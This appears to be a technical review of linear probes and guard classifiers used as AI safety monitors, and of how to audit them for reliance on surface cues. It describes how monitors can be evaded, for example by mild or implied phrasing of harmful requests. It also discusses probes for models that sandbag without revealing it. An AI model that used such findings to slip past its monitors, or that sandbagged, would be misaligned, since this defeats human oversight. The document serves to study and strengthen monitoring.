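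AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but put the chance that the overall account is correct at about 80%. Their main worry is the data, because language models both wrote and labelled the passages. Real datasets also rarely contain a cue that matches the label every time, so a weak feature may do better in practice than it did in these experiments.

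### Probes trained without the concept

Probes on image networks also pick up features that merely accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this by training probes to detect objects without showing them any examples of those objects. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without, using activations from a late layer of a ResNet-50.
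2. Run it on other pictures without horses until it has wrongly flagged 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on held-out pictures with and without horses.

Across 148 kinds of object, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who saw only the 74% might reasonably conclude that the probe trained on false positives had learned to detect horses.

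The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the ordinary probes also rely heavily on spurious features. But in their published algorithm, both probes use the same pictures as negatives, which makes the directions more similar whatever the positives show. Two mean-difference directions of pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.5 if they shared their negatives.

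The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that all the shared features are spurious. A picture wrongly flagged as a horse may show a cow, which also has legs and fur. Those features are part of how a horse looks, even though they don't distinguish it from a cow. A fence or a field would be a spurious cue in the usual sense, and the two cases can't be distinguished by accuracy. The paper therefore also proposes checking which part of the picture produces the probe's score.

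### How developers use probe monitors

Despite these risks, developers use probes because probes take little compute to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several ways of detecting requests for help with biological weapons. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, because a long prompt can dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage.

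They got better results with a running average. After each token, the new average is half the token's score plus half the previous average, and the prompt's score is the highest average reached. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier that needs 2% of the monitored model's computation, while adding almost no computation itself. But the four most recent tokens make up 94% of the average at any point, so one short alarming phrase can determine the prompt's score.

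*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that Anthropic then built around a linear probe. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a classifier that examined every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a single method that made the model answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

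Google's cyberattack probes can work in a similar way. Kramár and colleagues used the probe's answer when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining cases, around 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

These two-stage designs reduce the harm from one kind of surface cue. If a harmless biology question contains alarming words, the first probe sends it to a better classifier, which takes more computation but need not lead to a refusal. A harmful request in mild language is more dangerous, because it never reaches the second stage if the first probe gives it a low score. Anthropic warned in its 2025 study that attackers might exploit this, but did not test attacks aimed at its own probes.

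### Tests that change the wording

Probes for harmful requests often score almost perfectly on held-out prompts from their training datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that such scores reflect wording more than harm. They trained simple probes on the last token's activation in seven language models, each time pairing one dataset of harmful requests with one of ordinary prompts. The probes were at least 98% accurate, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

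Wang and colleagues' probes did far worse on harmful requests from other datasets. Probes trained on the harmful prompts of BeaverTailsEval caught 10.5% to 43.4% of the requests in two new datasets, depending on the model. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15.2%, and one caught none of the requests in one dataset. The ordinary prompts in training were mostly instructions, so these probes may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

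A second test used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the rest of the wording, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and several datasets, the probes' accuracy was between 63.0 and 90.6 percentage points lower on these prompts than on the original data. In the worst case, the probe correctly classified only 8% of them as harmless.

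GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on harmful prompts from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

| Model | Original data | Harm removed | Harm removed and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

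The recovery in the last column is good evidence that the probes had learned how AdvBench phrases its requests. The false alarms in the middle column may also have other causes, because some replacements produced odd text. One example in GPT-4o's instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Rephrasing the harmful prompts too would show whether the probes still detect harm when it is worded differently, or accept almost anything in an unfamiliar style.

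Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence that the models understand harm even though the probes don't detect it. That may be true, but this test used the original datasets, on which classifiers based on word counts also do well. Prompts with the harm removed would have been a better test.

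*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop. Removing words that strongly predicted the label cut the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no information about the label would score 0.5, but these probes instead ranked malicious prompts below benign ones more than 90% of the time.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Its probe has weights (3, 1) throughout, and only the cue in the test prompts changes:

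| Test prompts | Harmful average | Harmless average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | 0.99 |
| Cue absent from both classes | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | 0.59 |
| Cue reversed | (−1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.04 |

Removing the cue from both classes leaves the AUROC slightly above 0.5, because the probe still gives some weight to the concept. For the AUROC to fall below 0.10, the probe must score the edited malicious prompts as more benign than the benign prompts. Deleting words from malicious prompts might have this effect if it leaves them unusually bland while the benign prompts keep some alarming language. The result therefore shows that the probe relies strongly on surface features, but not that the activations contain no information about intent.

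Probes for a model's own misconduct can also depend on what the text says. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning reveals the behaviour. For example, the prompt may tell the model to underperform. Filtering out such passages lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

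They also trained models to show these behaviours without mentioning them. On these models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. A monitor is most useful when a model's output does not reveal what it is doing, and here the sandbagging probe was close to chance. However, these models may underperform without representing this as sandbagging, in which case no probe for sandbagging could detect it.

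The same problem affects probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions usually have a standard layout that real requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separates layout from purpose in a two-by-two design and finds that linear probes respond mostly to layout.

### Probes that work on new data

Some safety probes do generalise. The high-stakes probes described in the background section did well on conversations unlike their synthetic training data. A probe that had only learned the phrasing of its training set would probably do much worse.

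Wiryadi (2026) translated the test conversations into Indonesian, a language absent from the probes' training data, and ran the probes without retraining them. Mean AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B, so the probes could not have been matching particular English words.

The probes could still be relying on topic. Models trained on several languages often represent a word and its translation similarly, so a probe may still detect a cue such as medical vocabulary after translation. Wiryadi found features that were 10–15% more common in the Llama probe's errors than in its correct predictions, and these loosely matched financial and technical topics. The same analysis found nothing on Gemma. This was a five-week course project. Wiryadi considers the 6–13% drop from synthetic to natural conversations more pressing than the drop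 from translation.

Better evidence that probes can detect more than words comes from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which trained probes on XSTest, a dataset in which both classes contain the same alarming words. Each test used a group of prompts whose alarming words were absent from the probe's training data. The probes' AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the four base models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

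That margin may overstate how well the probes detected intent. The text classifier was trained on fewer than 450 prompts and had no information about words that did not appear in them. A language model has already learned which words have similar meanings, so a probe can treat a new word much like a similar one from its training data. Leung's probe could classify "glorious" at the embedding layer for the same reason. A text classifier with pretrained word vectors would be a fairer comparison.

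The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text classifier. Thresholds also transferred poorly, and one that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues because the training sets were very different. Combining a harmful dataset with an unrelated ordinary one lets a probe tell the classes apart by source. XSTest makes this much harder, and probes trained on it depended less on vocabulary. They still flagged many harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so matching the alarming words across classes reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

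### What changes to the training data achieve

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which cue and concept conflict. In the two-number example, suppose a share *q* of the training prompts in each class have the opposite class's cue. The average difference along the cue is then 3(1 − 2*q*), so the mean-difference probe gives the cue less weight. With *q* at 10%, the conflicting prompt still scores −3.1. Its score reaches zero only when *q* is 4/9, about 44%.

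Real probes may need far fewer conflicting examples. In the experiment with 37 features, the number of these examples mattered more than their share of the training set, for both probes and fine-tuned models. For probes, this may be because logistic regression gives the most weight to the examples it gets wrong, whereas a mean-difference probe weights all examples equally.

The researchers also added one whole missing combination, such as English code, to the training data, labelled by the feature the classifier had not been following. In 69% of pairs, the classifier then followed the intended feature on the fourth combination, which it had never seen. This usually failed when the cue was much stronger than the concept, and most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. For those features, training data may need to cover all four combinations.

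Training on pairs that differ only in intent, like those used for HaloGuard, could also make a probe rely less on a surface cue. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes this and reports a substantial improvement on prompts with shared vocabulary, but the result comes from a pilot, and the paper's abstract gives no figures.

Adding ordinary examples to a probe's training set helps in some circumstances. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails from very few positive examples. With one to ten spam emails, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of a balanced set raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on average. On text messages, the gain was only 0.012 and the probes caught slightly less spam at a strict threshold, so most of what they learned from the extra emails was evidently specific to email.

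Synthetic examples have a similar limit. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real examples. With ten or twenty times as many, the probes did worse, perhaps because they began to learn the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical.

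Varying the style of the training data may avoid this. According to OpenTrain's second-hand summary of a study, deception probes failed on unfamiliar styles but became almost perfect after training on a wider range of them. Kramár and colleagues report that their own cyberattack probes needed both varied training data and a suitable design to generalise broadly. Training on long prompts was possible but cost more than ten times as much, so they trained on short ones and used a design that coped better with long prompts.

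Training on harmless text from the same field doesn't always stop probes from reacting to surface cues. Anthropic's production probes trained on a substantial amount of such text, yet *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes still raised false alarms over technical terms in harmless conversations. The paper attributes this partly to how the probes combine token scores, which can let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

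Their solution was to change the training objective:

1. Average the token scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens.
2. Use the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows as the score for the conversation.
3. For harmless conversations, add a penalty when the scores of suspicious windows vary widely.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this detected 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes that also classify text while the model is still generating it. On shorter, more general high-stakes conversations, the improvement was only 0.3 to 1.1 points on a version of AUROC weighted towards low false-alarm rates.

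He and colleagues describe step 2 as requiring several pieces of evidence, but the formula as written allows windows to overlap. Each token belongs to 16 consecutive windows, so one token with a very high score can fill all eight places. Much of the suppression of isolated keywords may therefore come from the penalty in step 3. Even with a stricter rule, a harmless conversation between biologists could contain enough technical terms to fill eight separate windows.

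## Auditing a deployed safety classifier

An audit of a safety classifier starts with its verdicts, because they determine what gets blocked. Probes come later and help to explain the wrong verdicts.

| Step | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the concept | None |
| 2. List candidate cues | The training data, or a sample of wrong verdicts |
| 3. Build a test set with every combination of concept and cue | None |
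| 4. Measure how often the classifier flags each combination | Verdicts, and preferably scores |
| 5. Probe the activations for the concept and the cue | Activations |
| 6. Intervene on the cue | Verdicts, to edit the text; weights, to edit the model |
| 7. Repeat as traffic changes | The same as for the repeated steps |

To read activations, an auditor normally has to run the model themselves, which requires the weights. An auditor who can only send text to a provider and receive verdicts can't use probes, but can still do most of the audit, including editing cues out of the text.

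### Writing down the concept

Before seeing any verdicts, the auditor needs a written definition of a violation that settles hard cases. For example, the policy that Sandoval and Topcu used counts it as a violation when an assistant agrees to help with a harmful request but gives no harmful details. Llama Guard 3 and Beaver were not trained on that rule, and on one dataset their detection rate for these violations was about 12 percentage points lower than for violations of the rules they were trained on. Without a written definition, an auditor could mistake this difference in policy for reliance on a cue.

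It helps to have two people label the same sample independently. If they often disagree, the definition is too vague to audit against.

### Listing candidate cues

If the training data are available, the simplest search looks for words that go with one label. Tasawong and colleagues scored each word *w* and label *y* by

*p*(*w*, *y*) × log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) )

The score's first factor is how often the word and the label occur together, and its second is how much the word raises the label's probability. Common words tend to score higher. In a balanced dataset, a word that appears in 1% of prompts, 90% of them harmful, scores about 76 times as high as a word that appears in 0.01% of prompts, all of them harmful. In WildGuard's training data, words used to ask questions were the most typical of harmless prompts, while harmful prompts tended to be instructions.

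A cue can also be a kind of sentence, such as a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, which includes 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. The assistant refused in 10,651 of them, and all of these refusals were labelled "harmless". A guard trained on this dataset therefore gets no examples of responses that refuse but still contain something harmful.

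An auditor without the training data can still group the classifier's wrong verdicts by what they have in common. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, found that many of the harmful prompts its model missed used indirect phrasing or placed the request inside an elaborate story. Some of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes. The benchmark labelled "wipe out the competition" harmful, and it included fragments of longer conversations that nobody could classify without the rest. An auditor who checks the labels first avoids searching for the cue behind an error that the classifier didn't make.

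### Building the test set

If an auditor suspects that the classifier relies on alarming words, the test set needs both harmful and harmless prompts, some of each with alarming words and some without. Ordinary traffic contains few harmless prompts with alarming words or harmful prompts without them, so the auditor usually has to write these.

To create harmless prompts that contain alarming words, the auditor can use the method that produced the training pairs for *HaloGuard 1.0*. This method replaces a prompt's harmful purpose with one of nine legitimate ones, such as legal, historical or forensic interest, and changes little else.

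Harmful prompts without alarming words are harder to write, because softening the wording can also soften the request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, had language models rewrite 647 harmful requests in implied, plain and blunt versions. Checks by language models, and by people on a sample, confirmed that the intent had stayed the same. Karne then gave all versions to a chat model, Gemma 4 31B, which refused 344 of the requests in their blunt version but answered them in a softer one. For 297 of these, two graders both judged at least one answer harmful by the standard of the original request, so most of the softened requests were still requests for the same harmful thing.

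A language model that rewrites prompts also leaves traces of its own style in them. The auditor should have it rewrite the prompts in all four combinations, including those that already have the right words, so that its style isn't associated with any one combination. With 300 prompts per combination, a flag rate near 50% has a margin of error of just under six percentage points.

### Measuring the outputs: an invented example

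The numbers in this example are made up. An auditor runs a guard model on 300 prompts of each kind, and it flags the following shares:

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 58% |
| Harmless | 41% | 2% |

In the application's traffic, half of the prompts are harmful, and words and harm agree in 95% of cases. Harmful prompts with alarming words and harmless prompts without them therefore make up 47.5% of traffic each, and the other two kinds 2.5% each. The guard passes 59% of the harmless prompts with alarming words and 98% of those without, so its accuracy is

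0.475 × 96% + 0.025 × 58% + 0.025 × 59% + 0.475 × 98% ≈ 95%

The classifier is 95% accurate on this traffic, but a filter that flagged every prompt with an alarming word and nothing else would be just as accurate.

The table shows that the guard does more than such a filter, since harm raises the flag rate by 55 or 56 points when the words are held fixed. But the guard also relies on the words, which shift the flag rate by about 39 points when harm is held fixed. Words and harm conflict in only 5% of the traffic, but that traffic accounts for 42% of the errors.

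Reliance on alarming words also makes the guard easy to evade. It currently misses only about 6% of harmful prompts because most of them contain such words, but it would miss 42% if attackers learned to leave them out.

### How far guard models rely on wording

Real guard models show the same weakness. Tasawong and colleagues evaluated six of them on six safety datasets, and tested WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard more closely for keyword effects. They first built meaningless prompts from words typical of harmful training examples. Both guards generally flagged more prompts as the number of these words grew, which did not happen with random words. They also added words typical of harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. The number of harmful prompts missed rose from about 5 to 20 for WildGuard and from about 40 to 135 for NemoGuard.

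The first test shows only that the words can trigger a flag, since users rarely send a chatbot lists of random keywords. The six datasets are closer to normal use. In WildGuard's training data, words typical of the harmless class make up 33% of an average harmless prompt, and words typical of the harmful class make up 16.5%. XSTest has a similar mix (29.4% and 13.2%), and 98.4% of the prompts that WildGuard flagged there were harmful. In OR-Bench the mix is reversed (14.6% and 29.8%), and only 39.9% of the flagged prompts were harmful.

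This comparison has a weakness, because the share of correct flags also depends on how many of a dataset's prompts are harmful. In a third dataset, JailbreakBench, the harmless prompts differ even more from the training data (3.7% and 31.2%), but 68.8% of WildGuard's flags were correct, so keywords are not the only difference between the datasets.

Tasawong and colleagues also tried to subtract the effect of keywords. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, then subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled text from its score for the original. At full strength, subtracting the effect of harmful-sounding words raised the average share of flags that were correct from 69.2% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of harmful prompts caught from 93.6% to 86.3%. Subtracting the effect of harmless-sounding words had the opposite result.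 The keywords contribute to both correct and incorrect verdicts, so removing their influence without giving the guard a better way to recognise harm only trades one kind of error for another.

These tests covered prompts only. Feng and colleagues tested guards on responses by inserting a short refusal into harmful responses without changing anything else. Of the harmful responses that WildGuard had correctly flagged, it passed 37.7% after at least one of three such insertions. Neutral sentences did this for only 0.7%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe responses changed their verdicts on about 5%, hardly more than with neutral sentences. This fits the idea that WildGuard learned the cue from its training data, although the guards also differ in other ways.

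Karne's rewritten requests test wording more broadly, since they vary how directly a request states its aim. Each guard's threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Implied | Plain | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

The guards did worst on the implied requests. An application most needs them there, because Gemma answered 340 of the implied requests but only 12 of the 647 blunt ones. The guards caught between 4% and 55% of those 340. Probe monitors on Gemma's activations did no better, catching 21% to 24%.

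Defences against prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model processes, have a similar problem. Li (2026) found that a single token common in attack data could raise refusals of harmless text by up to 50%.

### Screening a long list of cues

The invented example began with one suspected cue. *UNMASK* describes an automated method that starts with hundreds:

1. A language model looks at training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
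2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a label in one part of the data and again in a second part.
3. A screen looks at examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually goes with. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often for them than for examples without the pattern.
4. A language model edits the pattern out of a text while keeping the meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The pattern counts as used if the classifier's probability for the label falls by a significant amount, at least three points on average.

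In the invented example, the guard flags 41% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 2% of those that don't. The screen in step 3 would compare these two rates.

The method's main test was on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and 10 remained after step 2. All 10 passed the step 3 screen on both BERT and RoBERTa. Step 4 confirmed nine on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Two classifiers trained on the same data can therefore rely on different cues, and examining the data alone would not show which cues each one uses.

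The pattern with the strongest link to a label failed the test on both models. When it was present, the odds of that label were ten times as high. The paper treats this failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Removing it lowered the label's probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for one of the confirmed patterns. It occurred in only 1% of the examples with that label, so the test may have had too few cases.

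On comments labelled for toxicity, step 4 confirmed all ten patterns on both models. If a comment contained several patterns, the edits removed them together, so the drop measured for each pattern is an upper limit. When patterns were removed one at a time, one of the ten failed on BERT. The largest drop, 67 points on BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot", but an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, so this pattern is arguably part of the concept.

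On film reviews, step 4 confirmed none of the 13 patterns it tested, all of which were words of praise or criticism. The paper describes this result as expected, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. By the same reasoning, step 4 should not have confirmed insults on the toxicity task, but they had the largest effect of all. The method can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to use the written definition to decide whether the pattern is a cue.

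Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 had kept the correct label. The method misses anything that a short program can't detect, such as topic or tone. The paper did not test guard models, but the method's first two steps found a cue like the one that Feng and colleagues studied. That cue was apologetic refusals, which had an odds ratio of 161 in the safety part of a collection of preferred and rejected AI answers.

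### Probing for the concept where the cue is absent

In the invented example, the guard passes 42% of harmful prompts without alarming words. It may have no information that these prompts are harmful, or it may have the information and give it too little weight. A concept probe can help to decide between the two:

1. Save the guard's activations for prompts of all four kinds, and fit a probe for harm on equal numbers of each. The words then can't help the probe to predict harm.
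2. Test the probe on new prompts without alarming words, comparing the harmful prompts that the guard passed with the harmless ones that it passed.
3. Score the same prompts with the guard's own output and with a word-count classifier.

Step 2 holds both the cue and the verdict fixed, so a probe that only counts alarming words would score at chance. *The Illusion of Intent* recommends test pairs with shared vocabulary for the same reason. The classifier misses about 126 of the 300 harmful prompts without alarming words, which is enough to compute a rough AUROC.

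If the probe's AUROC is high, say 0.93, the layer contains linearly readable information about harm that the verdict doesn't use, and new readout weights might be enough to repair the guard. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the information is not linearly readable at that layer. It may still be there in a nonlinear form, or at an earlier layer, so the auditor should try a nonlinear probe and test earlier layers before concluding that the guard needs retraining or replacing.

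If the guard's own score in step 3 ranks the missed prompts as well as the probe does, the readout already uses the information and only the threshold is wrong. In Karne's results, WildGuard's score separated implied requests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, yet WildGuard flagged only 54% of the implied requests at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more, but in the invented example it would also raise the false-flag rate on harmless prompts with alarming words, which is already 41%.

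A cue probe is less informative here because it will nearly always detect words that are in the input. Its main use is to supply a direction for an intervention.

### Correcting verdicts with a probe

Sandoval and Topcu used probes to find unused information in three real guards, and then used it to correct their verdicts. They worked with pairs of prompt and response from two datasets, 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 11,708 from WildGuardMix. A language model, GPT-5-Nano, judged each pair by a written policy, and its judgement served as the right answer. The method has four steps:

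1. Run the guard on each pair and save its verdict along with the last activation behind it, a vector of 4,096 or 5,120 numbers.
2. Separate the pairs by verdict. Fit one linear probe on the pairs that the guard called safe and another on those it called unsafe, each predicting whether the verdict agrees with the policy.
3. Adjust the probes' scores on separate data, so that verdicts with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.
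4. Reverse any verdict whose probability of being right is below one half.

The "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts need separate probes because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. The signs of a missed threat in polite language may have little in common with those of a wrongly blocked news report about violence, but a single linear probe has to use one weighted sum to detect both. Separate probes increased agreement with the policy in all 60 comparisons, across three guards, two datasets and ten random splits. Also adjusting the scores separately for each verdict made almost no further difference.

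The probes ranked right verdicts above wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.936 and 0.961. The corrections had the following effects:

| Guard and dataset | Agreement with the policy | Missed unsafe pairs caught | Harmless pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
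| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

A lower threshold would also catch more unsafe pairs, but only by blocking more harmless ones. In three of the six rows, the corrections caught more unsafe pairs and blocked fewer harmless ones, so the probes must have used information that the verdicts did not reflect.

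Sandoval and Topcu checked this further by giving the probes only the guard's confidence score. These probes caught 10 to 48 percentage points fewer of the missed unsafe pairs than probes given the guard's activations. The gap was smallest for Beaver, where the score alone caught 70% of the misses on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 81% from the activations. Much of Beaver's problem was therefore its threshold.

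A second check addressed the finding by Wang and colleagues that word counts can match safety probes. In Appendix B.6 of their paper, Sandoval and Topcu trained the same kind of classifier on short sequences of words and characters from the text. It caught 6.6% to 55.8% of the missed unsafe pairs, compared with 29.1% to 80.6% for the probes on activations, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 points in every row of the table. The researchers tuned the penalty on the probes' weights but not on the text classifier's, which slightly favours the probes but is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. The text classifier had no pretrained word vectors, so the result rules out simple word counting but not subtler surface cues.

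### What the judge's labels do to the result

The probes learn to agree with the judge, GPT-5-Nano, even where it is wrong. GPT-5-Nano matched the datasets' human labels on 91.9% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% of WildGuardMix. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the same corrections against the human labels, agreement rose in four of the six rows and fell in two. Both declines were on WildGuardMix, where agreement fell slightly for Llama Guard 3, from 95.0% to 94.6%, and more for WildGuard, from 98.7% to 95.7%. The corrections therefore more than tripled WildGuard's disagreements with the human labels.

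WildGuard's 98.7% is probably too high, because most of those pairs come from its own training set. Even so, a guard that already agrees with human labels more often than the judge does would gain little from training on the judge's labels. An auditor should measure the judge against human labels before using it to correct anything.

The human labels did confirm the other main result. Measured against those labels, the corrections caught 29% to 85% of the unsafe pairs that the guards had missed.

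None of this identifies the cue behind an error. A "safe" verdict may be wrong because the text was polite, because it contained a refusal, or because the guard was trained on a different policy, and the probe's single probability doesn't distinguish these causes. To test whether alarming words are responsible, the auditor has to run the corrected guard on the four kinds of prompt. If the corrections mainly fix the guard's reliance on alarming words, the 58% should rise and the 41% should fall, with little change in the other two rates. The test would also show whether the correcting probes had learned spurious cues from their own training traffic.

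### Intervening on the cue

Editing the text is the most direct intervention and needs no access to the model. Changing the activations can show more precisely what the verdict depends on. In one experiment on Qwen3Guard, Karne calculated the average difference between activations for the blunt and implied versions of half the requests. Karne then added this difference to the guard's activations for implied requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, without changing the text.

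The guard normally flagged 26% of these requests. Adding a fifth of the difference raised the rate to 57%, adding half raised it to 91%, and adding all of it raised it to 100%. Adding random vectors of the same length left the rate between 26% and 28%.

Blunt versions of harmful requests might also express more harm, so Karne repeated the test with a direction from 450 harmless prompts, rewritten at the same three levels. That direction could contain nothing about harmful content, but adding all of it still raised the flag rate to 96%. This is good evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm. However, Karne tested only one guard, and its verdicts may not depend on this direction as much in ordinary use as they did in the test.

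Feng and colleagues froze the guards' weights and searched for a small set of neurons and attention heads (the units that pass information between tokens) that produced the wrong verdicts on responses with an inserted refusal. They then switched that set off permanently. Across seven guards, this reduced the average share of harmful responses that a refusal could disguise from 16.4% to 3.4%. Accuracy on unaltered responses hardly changed, and the guards that also report refusals could still recognise genuine ones. The repair also worked on datasets other than those used to find the set.

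Retraining can achieve more, but it can also introduce new cues. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests in all three wordings and tested it on others:

| Training data | Implied harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | XSTest harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
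| The same, with harmless prompts in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

(The first column counts only implied requests that Gemma answered.)

In the second row, indirect wording appeared only in harmful examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless prompts in the same wordings to the training data largely fixed this. But the guard still flagged over 9% of XSTest's harmless prompts, because none of the harmless examples it was trained on contained alarming words. A version trained only on the original wording of the same harmful requests flagged even more of these prompts (13.7%), so the three wordings did not cause the false positives.

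Karne tried to fix that by adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench to the training data, but the version trained only on the original wording then caught 4% of the implied requests, down from 42%. OR-Bench's harmless prompts tend to be indirect themselves, so the guard learned to classify indirect requests as safe. The auditor therefore has to repeat the flag-rate test for every cue on the list after any repair.

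### Repeating the audit as traffic changes

A classifier's accuracy depends partly on the mix of prompts it receives. In the invented example, the guard's accuracy would be 89% if a prompt's wording and harmfulness agreed in 80% of traffic instead of 95%. The auditor can calculate this from the four flag rates and the new mix, without running the guard again, as long as the prompts of each kind still resemble those in the test set. New topics or styles of attack require new test prompts.

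Labelling traffic to notice such changes is expensive. Sandoval and Topcu's probes can help because they estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong without labels. A separate monitor for each type of verdict counts how many recent items have a low probability of being right, and raises an alarm if the count stays above its earlier level. The monitor for "safe" verdicts responds to missed violations, and the one for "unsafe" verdicts responds to excessive blocking. Counting blocked items would not reveal missed violations, because the guard lets them through.

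In 100 test runs on Llama Guard 3, a single new category of harm grew from 0% to 30% of traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, typically when the new category had reached 11.5%. It raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. A standard statistical test for changes in scores also detected the new category in all 100 runs, slightly later (at 13.4%) but without false alarms, so the probes' main advantage comes after the alarm.

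After each alarm, people or a judge label 300 items, and the researchers refit the probes on them. They accept the new probes if the rates of catching violations and of blocking harmless items are each at most five points worse than before the change. This succeeded within four attempts in 79 of 100 cases. The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of the 79, and the median gain was 1.4 points, so the old probes may have been good enough in many cases. In the remaining 21 cases, the next step would be to fine-tune the guard itself.

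The monitor can also fail without warning. In five longer tests, new categories of harm arrived one after another, and each successful repair made the latest category part of the normal traffic for later comparisons. Two of the tests ended when a new category caused no alarm. Without an alarm, the researchers got no new labels, so they could not tell whether the guard was missing violations. An auditor should therefore also label a random sample of traffic at regular intervals, including enough items that the guard passed to reveal harm that both the guard and the probes miss.
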